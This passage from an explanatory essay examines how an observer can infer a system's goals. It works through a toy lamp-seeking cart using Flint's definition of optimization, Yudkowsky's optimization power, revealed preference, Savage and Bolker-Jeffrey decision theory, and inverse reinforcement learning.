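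Tugby suspects that no such analysis will work, and explores the idea that being directed at a goal is a real property of a system, which explains what the system would do but is distinct from it. That may be the right way to define goal-directedness, but it matters less to someone gathering evidence, who can keep the salmon out of the room and release a mouse one day and a bird another.

### Scoring an outcome against itself

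The end-state rule also makes every system look as successful as possible. Yudkowsky's measure of *optimization power* makes this precise. It takes a ranking of the possible outcomes, finds the share that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved, and converts that share into bits:

optimization power = −log₂(outcomes ranked at least as high ÷ all outcomes)

Reaching the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good. Each extra bit halves that share. The ranking doesn't have to reflect anyone's preferences. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another Dovetail page, counts a ball rolling downhill as optimizing, since its state moves steadily up an ordering. According to the page, comparing how strongly two trajectories optimize typically requires something beyond an ordering, such as a probability measure.

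Suppose an observer ranks the cart's seven possible stopping cells by their distance from the lamp in cell 5, nearest first. The table compares the scores from this fixed ranking with those from the end-state rule, which gives the top rank to whichever cell the cart reached.

| Cart stops in | Bits, ranked by closeness to cell 5 | Bits, with the reached cell ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 5 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
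| Cell 4 or 6 | 1.22 | 2.81 |
| Cell 3 | 0.81 | 2.81 |
| Cell 2 | 0.49 | 2.81 |
| Cell 1 | 0.22 | 2.81 |
| Cell 0 | 0 | 2.81 |

With the fixed ranking, a cart that stops in a random cell averages about 0.97 bits, so a lamp-seeking cart that regularly scores log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, stands out. With the end-state rule, both carts score 2.81 bits every time. The measure works properly, but the observer has given it a ranking that depends on the result.

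Counting outcomes assumes they would all be equally likely without optimization, which is often unrealistic. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with the probability of doing at least as well by default. This makes the measure more useful when the ranking is fixed, but it makes the end-state rule look even worse. If the corridor slopes to the right, for example, a cart without a motor might roll to cell 6 on 63 runs out of 64 and get stuck in cell 5 on the other. The end-state rule ranks the reached cell first, so a run ending in cell 6 scores about 0.02 bits, while the run ending in cell 5 scores 6 bits even though the cart got stuck there by accident.

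A comment on the same post describes a milder version of this mistake. A ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole more often than in a smaller one, so we could assign each hole a value based on how often the ball ends up there. The commenter admits that measuring the ball's optimization power against those values "gets a bit circular". Averaging over many runs makes the frequencies more reliable, but the observer is still judging the ball by a standard derived from its own behavior.

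Yudkowsky raised this problem with an example about coins. If you flip a coin 30 times and get a random-looking string of heads and tails, how do you know that no mind wanted exactly that string? There are 2³⁰ possible strings, a little over a billion, so the string that came up scores 30 bits if it is ranked first. Any other string would score the same if it were ranked first instead.

Yudkowsky answers that saying what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of what happens. Reporting the flips directly takes 30 bits, one per flip. Reporting them as the work of a mind with a target also takes 30 bits, to specify the target. The flips then need no further bits, but the description must also include the existence of the mind, which makes it slightly longer than the direct report.

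A second set of flips could change this. If the same string comes up again, the direct report takes 60 bits, while a report that names the string once takes about 30, so the repetition would show that the string was worth naming. Even then, a mind may not be the best explanation. As Yudkowsky says, if a coin lands heads every time, there is no need to add that it *wants* to land heads.

The coin example supports the view in *Defining optimization* that trivial targets are no serious threat, because it suggests excluding them by requiring an observer either to fix the target before seeing the result or to show that naming the target makes the overall description shorter. The end-state rule meets neither condition, because it defines the target as whatever result occurred.

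### What an end state is evidence of

An end state can still be good evidence of the goal if the observer specifies how often the system reaches its goal and what happens when it doesn't. Suppose the cart is trying to reach one of the seven cells, and each is equally likely in advance. It stops in its target cell with probability 0.94 and in each of the other six with probability 0.01. If it stops in cell 5, the probability that cell 5 was its target is 0.94. For a less reliable cart that stops in its target with probability 0.4 and in each other cell with probability 0.1, that probability is only 0.4. If the cart stops at random, the probability stays at one in seven.

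The kind of error matters as well as the amount. If an observer knows that a cart always stops one cell to the left of its target and finds the cart in cell 5, the observer can infer with certainty from the end state that the target was cell 6. The end-state rule would still give the wrong answer, cell 5.

Inferring that a system is optimizing at all requires similar caution. Yudkowsky treats a highly optimized outcome as strong evidence of an optimizer because it would be so surprising without one. A commenter on the post replies that the observer also needs to know how likely the outcome would be with an optimizer. If any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits of optimization, an outcome of only 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

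On the original run, the more reliable cart stops in cell 5 with probability 0.94 under both L and F, so that result doesn't change the odds between them. If the lamp is then moved to cell 0 and the cart stops there, the result has probability 0.94 under L and 0.01 under F, so this one additional end state favors L by 94 to 1.

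## Goals as states a system returns to

One run can't distinguish a cart that was heading for cell 5 from one that ended up there by accident. Many runs can, if the cart finishes in cell 5 wherever it starts and goes back there when someone pushes it away. The AI researcher Alex Flint built a definition of optimization on this idea in *The ground of optimization* (2020). An *optimizing system*, in Flint's sense, tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. The definition has four parts:

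- The *configuration space* contains every arrangement the whole system could be in. For the cart, that covers the controller, the corridor and the lamp, because Flint doesn't assume that one part optimizes and another part undergoes optimization.
- The *basin of attraction* contains the starting configurations from which the tendency holds.
- The *target configuration set* contains the configurations toward which the system moves. It must be smaller than the basin.
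- *Perturbations* are changes that someone or something makes while the system is running. The system must keep moving toward the same target set afterwards, at least for some kinds of change.

Flint's definition becomes a rule for attributing goals if we add that a system's goal is to be in its target set, though Flint doesn't present it as a theory of goals. Philosophers in the mid-twentieth century proposed something similar. Tugby summarizes their two criteria as plasticity (reaching an outcome from different starting points or by different routes) and persistence (compensating for disturbances). Flint's definition adds the comparison of sizes.

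### The cart started in every cell

Suppose the lamp stays in cell 5 and an observer starts the cart in each cell in turn. The table lists the cell where the cart stops from each start.

| Starting cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart that follows L or F | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cart that follows M | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Now the observer starts each cart in cell 2, lets it make two moves to cell 4, and pushes it back to cell 1. The carts that follow L and F go to cell 5 as before. The cart that follows M has only one move left, so it stops in cell 2. If the observer pushes it again after it has stopped, it stays wherever the push leaves it. M's cart can therefore finish in any of the seven cells, so it has no target set smaller than the corridor. The other two carts each have a basin of seven cells and a target of one.

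Like taking the most common end state over many runs, this allows for an occasional failure but not a systematic fault. The thermostat with the faulty thermometer brings the room back to 23 degrees every time someone opens a window.

The observer also has to decide how long the tendency must last, because a sealed system eventually runs down. Flint suggests assuming an outside power source or setting a time limit, either of which would keep a flat battery from counting as the cart's goal.

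### A ball, a square root and a bottle cap

A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone moves it along the way. Flint accepts that it therefore meets the definition, but treats optimization as a matter of degree and considers the ball a weak case. The ball still reaches the bottom after a change in its position or speed, but not if someone puts a barrier in its way or reshapes it into a cube. If a robot lifts the ball over barriers, the combined system can recover from many more disturbances. It can also fail in new ways, since a tiny change to the robot's code might disable it or make it carry the ball uphill.

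Flint's computing example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2. At a guess of 1 the slope is −4, and the program subtracts a thousandth of the slope, giving 1.004. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the following steps bring it back toward 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such tampering. Flint counts this one as an optimizing system, but one robust only to changes in the guess.

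Flint says that the first guess can be any number, which isn't quite right for the program as written. A guess of −1 leads to −1.41421 instead. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops immediately. A guess of 100 becomes about −3,899 on the next step, and the guesses then grow without limit. These results are consistent with the definition, since Flint expects every basin to have an edge, but someone who tried only guesses from 1 to 10 would never find that edge.

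A commenter on the essay raises a harder case, a program that solves for the minimum by algebra in a single step. It seems to optimize at least as well as Flint's program, but it has no series of guesses to disturb. If its answer counts as a target because it replaces whatever was in the computer's output register, then any program that always prints the same number would have a target too.

The bottle cap example comes from *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, by the AI researcher Daniel Filan. A bottle holds water much more reliably with a lid than without one, but Filan thinks the lid is just a rigid object made by someone who wanted the water to stay inside. Flint agrees that the capped bottle isn't an optimizing system. Its basin and target are the same set, the arrangements with all the water inside, and a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

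Another commenter objects that the first reason depends on how Flint chose the basin. If the water molecules could start anywhere in a sealed room, and a special cap let them into the bottle but not out, they would gradually collect inside and the system would qualify. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) offers a way to remove this choice by defining the basin as the largest set of starting conditions from which the system reaches the target. The molecules' behavior then determines the basin. With an ordinary cap, it contains only arrangements with the water already in the bottle, while with the one-way cap it contains arrangements with the water anywhere in the room.

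However, requiring the basin to be larger than the target has a drawback. Suppose a guard's only aim is to keep a chess set undisturbed, and the guard loses interest once anyone moves a piece. The guard may work hard and cleverly but never restores the board, so the guard falls in the same category as the bottle cap under this definition.

### Whether the ball should count

In comments on the essay, Flint also accepts that a galaxy with a large black hole added to it is an optimizing system, and concedes that the definition is not yet a good account of agency. That position is reasonable for defining optimization, but the definition is less useful to an observer who wants to know a system's goal, because it implies that every marble in a bowl has one.

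Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. Ernest Nagel, who defended a definition based on plasticity and persistence, admitted that those criteria alone would cover nearly every process and so would distinguish nothing. Nagel's remedy was to require that independent variables govern the system, and Bedau tries several versions of it:

- Requiring two independent variables excludes a simple pendulum. It doesn't exclude one that hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature.
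- Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber pendulum, but not a steel pendulum with a magnet underneath.
- Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum. It also excludes the kidneys and muscles that regulate the water in a mammal's blood, because each responds separately to the water level.

*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with a newer proposal. Heylighen (2023) equates goal-directedness with convergence to an attractor, but only in systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium. This requirement excludes the ball in the bowl, but it also excludes the lifelike patterns in Lenia, a computer simulation with no explicit energy variable, even though those patterns meet many of the usual criteria for goal-directedness.

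Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argues in a review of Flint's essay that its account lacks learning. An agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. The ball can't do this, because its success depends on the shape of one valley. Kosoy's condition would exclude the ball, but also a lamp-seeking cart that has a fixed program and can't learn.

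### How small the target must be

Flint gives no threshold for "small". A cart that moves from cell 0 to cell 1 and otherwise stays where it is can start in any of seven cells and ends in one of six, so its target is smaller than its basin. On the logarithmic measure from the previous section, it scores log₂(7/6), or about 0.22 bits, while the lamp-seeking cart scores 2.81. An observer can reasonably ignore the first cart, but has to choose the cutoff score themselves.

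Without a limit on the target's size, we could count every place a system might drift to as its target. The pushed M cart's target would then be all seven cells, and nothing the cart did could count against that description. The universe as a whole moves toward maximum entropy, but states close to maximum entropy make up nearly all of its possible configurations, so Flint calls it at most an extremely weak optimizing system.

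The result also depends on what the observer counts as part of a configuration. Suppose the lamp-seeking cart has ten status lights, which its controller switches off at every step. Including the lights raises the number of configurations from 7 to 7,168, but the target is still a single configuration. The score therefore rises from 2.81 bits to 12.81, although the cart is no better at finding the lamp. A commenter on Flint's essay similarly notes that a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero seems more powerful the more memory the variable occupies.

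More detail can also change a "no" into a "yes". With M's step counter included and the lamp fixed, there are 28 states, and the cart moves from all of them to the seven in which the counter has reached "3 or more". Pushing the cart along the corridor doesn't change that, so having finished moving is a robust target for M's cart after all. The same is true of colliding billiard balls, which Flint denies form an optimizing system because moving one ball changes the final arrangement. If a configuration includes the balls' speeds, friction brings them all to rest from any start, and a push only delays this.

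Flint recommends describing systems physically, down to the arrangement of their atoms, but counting those arrangements creates a worse problem. Another commenter points out that entropy tends to increase in a closed system, so the atoms have more possible arrangements at the end than at the beginning. Even a mushroom growing in a sealed box would then have a target larger than its basin. To get the intended answer, an observer has to group arrangements by features such as "contains a grown mushroom" or "cart in cell 5", and the choice of features affects which goals the observer can find with the rule.

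*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* tries to make the definition precise for a grid of squares that switch on and off according to fixed rules. It considers measuring a target by the number of patterns in it, the size of those patterns or the complexity of its description, but doesn't settle on one. It also reports that, by one natural criterion, every finite pattern is an optimizing system, because each survives the addition of stray squares that die out on their own.

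### Goals without a resting place

A system's goal may be an activity. Flint allows for this by including limit cycles, in which a system settles into repeating a sequence of states, all of them in the target set. Flint's example is a satellite in orbit, but earlier in the same essay Flint correctly says that a satellite isn't an optimizing system, because a push permanently changes its orbit. A pendulum clock is a better example, since its mechanism restores the usual swing after a small push.

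A cart that patrols between cell 0 and cell 5 also fits, but awkwardly. Its target set isn't small, since it contains six of the seven cells, and a cart that wandered at random among those six would have the same set. The order of the visits makes it a patrol, and a set of cells doesn't record order. Adding the cart's direction of travel to the state gives 14 states, and the patrol uses ten of them.

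The observer also has to decide whether a state counts as a goal if the system only passes through it. The Game of Life post distinguishes *achieving* a property, which means having it at least momentarily, from *fixing* it, which means keeping it from some point on. The patrolling cart achieves "be in cell 3" on every trip but never fixes it. If achieving were enough, each cell on the route would count as a separate goal.

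Other goals have no target set to reach. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, for example, will try to go faster from any state. Ranking the states would accommodate such goals, but Flint worries that some ranking can be found to fit any system. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* adds that a ranking doesn't determine when to check the result or how to combine the results of different moments. A ranking also can't handle chance. Suppose one cart reaches the best cell half the time and the third-best otherwise, while another always reaches the second-best. To tell which cart did better, we need numerical values, which neither a ranking nor a target set supplies.

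### A stronger player standing by

Filan originally used the bottle cap to argue against a different kind of definition, under which a system optimizes for an outcome if that outcome does better than it would without the system, or with the system's parts randomly scrambled. The bottle cap meets this definition, and so does Filan's liver. Without a liver, Filan would die and stop earning money, so the definition implies that the liver is optimizing Filan's bank balance.

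Besides counting too much as optimization, as in those cases, the test can count too little. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024), Filan gives an example in which Filan is playing Go and choosing moves in order to win. Unknown to Filan, the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind them, ready to take over if Filan starts playing terribly or disappears. Suppose Filan has a 60% chance of winning and Shin would have a 95% chance. Removing Filan then makes a win more likely, so by this test Filan isn't optimizing to win, and may even seem to be optimizing to lose.

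The case is a counterexample to definitions that compare the outcome with what would happen if the system were missing or scrambled. Filan thinks Flint's definition still works, "maybe only if I'm playing a weaker opponent", since otherwise the game wouldn't tend toward a win. Flint's definition also avoids the liver problem, because it applies to the whole system and doesn't require identifying which part is optimizing.

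That makes it less useful for finding out what the player wants. If Filan were replaced with someone trying to lose, Shin would take over after a few terrible moves, and the game would still tend toward a win. The whole system would have the same target as before, although the player would have the opposite goal.

A reply to Filan's post describes a mistake that doesn't involve a second player. Alice has spent her life in a room with a button, and people outside have given her every reason to believe that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, when it actually destroys them. Alice loves paintings, so she keeps pressing the button. If someone hangs new paintings, she will destroy those too. An observer who looks only at the end state would conclude that she hates art.

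### The lamp and the cell

As long as the lamp stays in cell 5, the carts that follow L and F have the same basin and the same target, however often someone pushes them. The extra runs don't rule out any of the 63 possible target sets that fitted the single run, because all of those sets contain cell 5 and a cart ends there every time.

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* treats every property that a pattern robustly achieves as a possible objective, and suggests looking for the smallest or simplest. The smallest set here is cell 5 alone. That seems a sensible choice, but a cart whose goal would be met equally well in cell 6 would get the same description if it always ended up in cell 5. Choosing the smallest set also doesn't distinguish L from F.

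Moving the lamp does distinguish L from F. When the state includes the lamp's cell, the two target sets are equally small, so their size gives no reason to prefer L or F before the observer moves the lamp. Flint's definition doesn't specify which disturbances to try or how to describe this one. If the lamp is part of the system, moving it is a disturbance from which the L cart recovers by going to the lamp. If the system is only the cart and the corridor, the same move looks like a change of goal, because a cart that used to return to cell 5 now returns to cell 0.

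## What choices reveal about utility and belief

With the lamp moved to cell 0, the cart can no longer be at the lamp and in cell 5 at once, so it has to choose between them. Economists infer what people want from choices of this kind. They compare the option a person took with the options the person passed up, and attribute to the person a utility function that ranks the chosen option at least as high as the rest. Paul Samuelson proposed this approach, now called *revealed preference*, in 1938 so that economists could study demand without making claims about buyers' minds.

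### Consistent and inconsistent purchases

Suppose that on Monday apples cost $1 each and pears cost $2. A buyer spends $9 on one apple and four pears, when four apples and one pear would have cost $6. On Tuesday the prices are swapped. The buyer now spends $9 on four apples and one pear, when Monday's bundle would have cost $6.

On Monday the buyer could have bought Tuesday's bundle and spent the remaining $3 on more fruit. If more fruit is always better, Monday's bundle must be worth more than Tuesday's. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's purchase implies that Tuesday's bundle is worth more than Monday's. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit can explain both purchases.

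*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) sets out the general condition. A bundle is *revealed preferred* to another if the buyer took it when the other cost no more, and *strictly* revealed preferred if the other cost less. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* forbids cycles in which a chain of revealed preferences leads from bundle A to bundle B, but B is strictly revealed preferred to A. The buyer above violates the axiom with a cycle of two bundles, but longer cycles can occur even when no two bundles conflict directly.

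The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that any finite set of purchases that satisfies this condition fits some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function. To find one, we give each purchase *t* a utility number u and a positive number λ such that, for every other purchase *s*,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle *s* at prices *t* − cost of bundle *t* at prices *t*).

For the inconsistent buyer, the cost difference is −3 both times, so each bundle's number would have to be lower than the other's. If the buyer instead takes the $6 bundle each day, the difference is +3, and both inequalities hold whether the numbers are equal or either bundle's is slightly higher. These purchases are consistent, but they don't reveal which bundle the buyer likes better, because each day the bundle not chosen cost more than the buyer spent.

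Afriat's theorem also assumes that more is better, or at least that a slightly better option always exists nearby. Without this assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, a constant utility function explains any purchases. In the same way, an objective that values all outcomes equally explains any behavior.

### What counts as the same option

An observer can check the cart's choices for consistency even though it doesn't buy anything. Suppose the cart starts in cell 2 twice, first with the lamp in cell 5 and then with the lamp in cell 0, and can reach every cell both times. If we treat the options as cells and rule out ties, a cart that follows L is inconsistent, because it chooses cell 5 over cell 0 and then cell 0 over cell 5. A cart that follows F is consistent, because it chooses cell 5 both times.

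If the options are "at the lamp" and "away from the lamp", the verdicts switch. L's cart always chooses the lamp, while F's cart chooses it once and then rejects it. If each option specifies both the cart's cell and the lamp's, the two situations have no options in common, so neither cart can contradict itself.

The economist Amartya Sen made a similar objection to consistency conditions in general. A polite dinner guest takes an apple when there are two in the basket, but takes nothing when only one is left. If we describe the options as "an apple" and "nothing", the guest seems to have reversed a preference. We could restore consistency by treating "the last apple" as a different option, but we know to do that only because we know something about manners. Choices therefore can't settle whether the cart follows L or F until the observer has decided which differences between options may matter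 to the cart.

### From a ranking to a scale

Once the options are fixed, choices among sure outcomes can reveal a ranking. Suppose an observer rules out each cell the cart chooses until only one is left. If the cart has a fixed ranking of the seven cells without ties, six choices are enough to find it. They don't reveal how much better one cell is than the next, because scores of 7, 6, 5 and so on fit the choices just as well as scores of 700, 6, 5 and so on.

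An observer can measure the missing distances between utilities by having the cart choose among lotteries. The observer could assign cell 5 a utility of 1 and cell 0 a utility of 0, then offer a choice between cell 3 for certain and a conveyor that takes the cart to cell 5 with probability p and to cell 0 otherwise. If the cart is indifferent when p is 0.6, cell 3 has a utility of 0.6. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem lets the observer pick a different zero point and unit, but cell 3's utility will still be six-tenths of the way from cell 0's to cell 5's.

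The method assumes the cart believes the conveyor's stated probabilities. If the cart assigns a lower probability than stated to the conveyor going to cell 5, the observer will infer the wrong value for cell 3.

### Rain, dry weather and a dollar

For most events, nobody can state the probabilities in advance, so the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives both probabilities and utilities from choices. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely.

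Suppose a person is indifferent between a bet that pays a dollar if it rains and a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't. They may think that rain has a probability of 0.5 and value the dollar equally whether or not it rains. Or they may think that rain has a probability of 0.25 and value the dollar three times as much when it rains, perhaps because they would need a taxi. The two bets are still worth the same to them in the second case, because 0.25 × 3 equals 0.75 × 1.

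Offering more bets doesn't help. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general recipe. Replace the probability p of each state with any other positive probability q, and multiply the utility of every outcome in that state by p/q. The product of probability and utility stays the same, so the expected utility of every bet does too. In the rain example, the factors are 2 for rain and 2/3 for dry weather. If utility is proportional to money, a bet that pays $9 in rain and $3 in dry weather is worth 6 under both explanations:

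0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.25 × 18 + 0.75 × 2 = 6.

Savage's theorem nevertheless gives a unique probability, because it is limited to utility functions that assign an outcome the same value in every state. The axioms don't imply this restriction. Preferences that satisfy them can be explained just as well by a utility function that varies with the state. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls state-independence a "convention".

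The probability an observer infers from someone's choices can even depend on which currency the observer assumes has a constant value. In a case that Baccelli adapts from the statistician Mark Schervish and colleagues, two currencies trade one for one if some event happens. If it doesn't, a unit of the first buys only half a unit of the second. Someone is indifferent between winning a unit of the first currency if the event happens and winning a unit of it if the event doesn't. An observer who assumes that the first currency has a constant value will infer that the person gives the event a probability of 1/2. An observer who assumes this of the second currency will infer 1/3, because the person is indifferent between a unit of it if the event happens and half a unit if it doesn't.

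The same trade-off arises if the cart can't see the lamp, which is in either cell 0 or cell 5. If the cart is indifferent between the two destinations, it may consider both positions equally likely, or it may assign cell 5 a probability of 0.25 and value finding the lamp there three times as much.

### Attempts to separate belief from value

Some state-dependence shows up in choices. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a well-known example that the game theorist Robert Aumann raised in letters to Savage. Mrs. Smith is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants to know what her husband, a surgeon, thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the result.

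In one version, Mr. Smith thinks his wife is as likely to live as to die. If she lives, he values money in proportion to its amount. If she dies, he becomes more cautious and values x dollars at √x. He can bet that she dies, or he can bet that she survives and a one-in-five draw also comes up, which has a probability of 0.1. With a $100 prize, the first bet is worth 5 to him and the second is worth 10. With a $9 prize, the first is worth 1.5 and the second 0.9. The event he prefers to bet on changes with the size of the prize, which violates one of Savage's axioms, so an observer can tell that something is wrong.

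There is no such warning if her death would halve the value of every dollar to Mr. Smith. He would then bet exactly like a man who values money equally whether she lives or dies and believes she has a 2/3 chance of surviving. Mrs. Smith would use that figure to decide whether to have the operation, although her husband believes her chance is 1/2.

Karni and the economist David Schmeidler proposed asking people about more than their preferences between bets. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalizes their result. It uses a second set of preferences, over lotteries that give a stated probability for each combination of weather and money, such as "rain and a dollar". Suppose someone imagines that the chance of rain is 0.25 and is then indifferent between getting a dollar if it rains and getting one if it stays dry. Money must be worth three times as much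 to them in rain. If they are also indifferent between the two real bets, their actual probability for rain must be 0.25.

*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) finds that the Karni–Schmeidler approach guarantees a unique answer, while a related system by Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and doesn't guarantee one.

But these preferences are hypothetical, because nobody can offer a real choice between "rain and a dollar" and "dry weather and a dollar" at stated odds. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices. An observer can ask Mr. Smith to imagine such a lottery, but this method doesn't work for the cart.

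The economist Jacques Drèze instead studied cases in which people can influence the event itself. If Mr. Smith could pay to raise his wife's chance of survival from 50% to 51%, the amount he would pay would depend on how much he valued her survival. That amount could help to separate this value from his beliefs. Later writers thought that choices could separate the two only when people had such influence. Baccelli disagrees and argues that, under certain assumptions, observers can identify beliefs without it, especially if people don't maximize expected utility.

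### What the Bolker–Jeffrey theory leaves open

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided the distinction between states and prizes. In his theory, people have preferences between propositions, such as "it rains and I have a dollar". The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Jeffrey therefore did not have to assume that a dollar is worth the same whether or not it rains.

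The price is a weaker uniqueness result, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved. If we set the value V of a proposition that is certain to be true at 0, the same preferences also fit

P′ = P × (1 + cV) and V′ = V / (1 + cV)

for any number c that keeps 1 + cV positive everywhere, apart from a further choice of unit for V. For example, suppose that rain and dry weather each have a probability of 0.5, rain has a value of 1 and dry weather has a value of −1, and no proposition lies outside that range. With c = 0.5, the probability of rain becomes 0.75 and its value 2/3, while dry weather gets a probability of 0.25 and a value of −2. The average is still 0 and every preference is unchanged, but rain is now three times as likely as dry weather instead of equally likely.

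The probability is unique only if values have no upper or lower limit, because c must then be 0. An observer would need a reason to attribute such values to the cart, and finitely many choices couldn't provide one.

### Choices that nothing dominates

The statistician Abraham Wald reached a similar result without starting from preferences. His *complete class theorem* concerns options whose payoffs depend on an unknown state. One option *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In the simplest case, with finitely many states and the freedom to pick options at random, every undominated option maximizes expected payoff for some assignment of probabilities to the states.

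Suppose again that the cart can't see the lamp. It collects 1 unit of light if it goes to the correct end of the corridor, 0 if it goes to the wrong end, and 0.6 if it stops in the middle. Stopping in the middle is the best option if the probability that the lamp is in cell 5 is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the middle provided only 0.4 units, no probability would make it the best choice, because choosing an end by coin toss would average 0.5 units wherever the lamp was.

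A cart that avoids dominated options therefore acts as if it had beliefs, but we can't infer particular beliefs from its choices. If light from a lamp in cell 5 is worth three times as much to the cart, the same options remain undominated, because dominance compares payoffs within each state. The middle is then the best option at probabilities from about 0.18 to 0.33. So the theorem allows the same trade-off between belief and value as the rain example.

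### Whether the utilities and beliefs are real

Savage's and Bolker's results are *representation theorems*, which show that if preferences satisfy certain conditions, some combination of probabilities and utilities represents them. Several philosophers deny that these theorems show what a person really believes or wants.

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. One can replace each probability p with 9p + 1, so that an impossible event gets 1 and a certain event gets 10. If rain and dry weather are equally likely, each then gets 5.5, and they add up to 11 instead of 10. If the rule for evaluating bets subtracts 1 from each degree of belief before multiplying by utility, every bet has nine times its original value, so every preference stays the same.

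*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft reply, treats this particular rival as a change of notation, like recording lengths on a scale where joining two rods multiplies their numbers instead of adding them, which would leave the rods unchanged. The draft doesn't treat the state-dependent rival this way, because someone who thinks that rain is unlikely and badly needs money when it comes has a different psychology from someone who thinks the chances are even. This distinction is useful for attributing goals, because an equivalence class can contain both rescaled versions of one explanation and explanations that differ in substance.

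Meacham and Weisberg make a broader objection in *Rejecting Representationalism*, a draft of their 2011 paper *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. Representing a bank machine as a human teller "with a tireless work ethic" doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences. A representation theorem would still assign Holmes his old beliefs and utilities, because it uses only his preferences.

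Meacham and Weisberg add that people often don't seem to maximize expected utility. Many shoppers will cross town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could say that these shoppers value large percentage discounts for their own sake. But if we adjust utility to fit every such impulse, Meacham and Weisberg think it becomes merely "the residue of preference once belief is factored out" and no longer measures what people want.

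Many economists would say that a utility function only summarizes the pattern in a person's choices. On their view, pears have more utility for a buyer because the buyer chooses them, not the other way around. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) opposes recent attempts to revive this view and notes that philosophers usually object to it on grounds of belief and causality. If a preference is only a pattern in choices, it is hard to see how it could cause any of them.

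The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that what someone chooses depends on what they think their options will lead to, so choices reveal preferences only to an observer who knows those beliefs. Alice is an extreme case, because she pressed a button that she thought created paintings when it actually destroyed them. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman concludes that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thinks its defenders turned a reasonable concern about testing theories into a mistaken ban on mentioning mental states.

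The economists' reply works well if the aim is to predict more choices of the same kind, since rival explanations that fit all the bets make the same predictions about those choices. It is less helpful when someone's beliefs change. Suppose that both people in the rain example accept a forecast that the chance of rain is 0.25. The one who valued money equally in all weather will now prefer the bet on dry weather, while the one who valued it three times as much in rain will remain indifferent. Bets made after the forecast can therefore distinguish between explanations that no earlier bet could. But the observer has to know that both people accept the forecast, which is itself a fact about their beliefs.

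### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Two papers from August 2026 examine how much of this ambiguity remains when a system makes many decisions in sequence. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods that economists and machine-learning researchers use to infer preferences from such decisions. Researchers start with a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and try to recover the person's reward function, discount factor and beliefs about what each action leads to.

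By their count, a problem with S states and A actions has 1 + S(A − 1) + S²A unknown numbers, but the policy supplies only S(A − 1). The cart with a fixed lamp has seven cells and three actions, so there are 162 unknowns and 14 known numbers. More runs would make the 14 numbers more accurate but wouldn't add any new ones.

Researchers therefore have to assume some of the answer. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, and then infer what people want. Others assume the reward and infer the beliefs. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers assumed that professional tennis players get a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then estimate from the players' serves how the players thought serve direction affected their chances. That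 reward seems a safe assumption for professionals, but doing the same for the cart would mean assuming L to find out what the cart believes about the corridor.

Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, asks how much an observer could learn about the probabilities in a system's model of the world under much better conditions. The observer knows the discount factor and can see which actions the system considers best for every reward function of a given type. The answer depends on the type:

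- If rewards depend only on the current state, very different models can lead to the same choices. In one of Batra's examples, there are two states and two actions. Under one model, switching to the better action raises the chance of moving from state 0 to state 1 from 0.2 to 0.6. Under the other, it raises it only from 0.4 to 0.5. The same action is best under both models for every such reward.
- If rewards can also depend on the action, the observer can charge a fee for an action and see when it stops being worthwhile. This reveals exactly how much better one action is than another, but still not the probabilities themselves. For a seven-cell cart whose moves all have some chance of ending in any cell, 126 numbers describe the model, and the models that fit form a family with 42 dimensions.
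- If rewards can depend on the next state as well, they work like bets on where an action will lead. They reveal the probabilities for every state in which the system has at least two actions to choose from.

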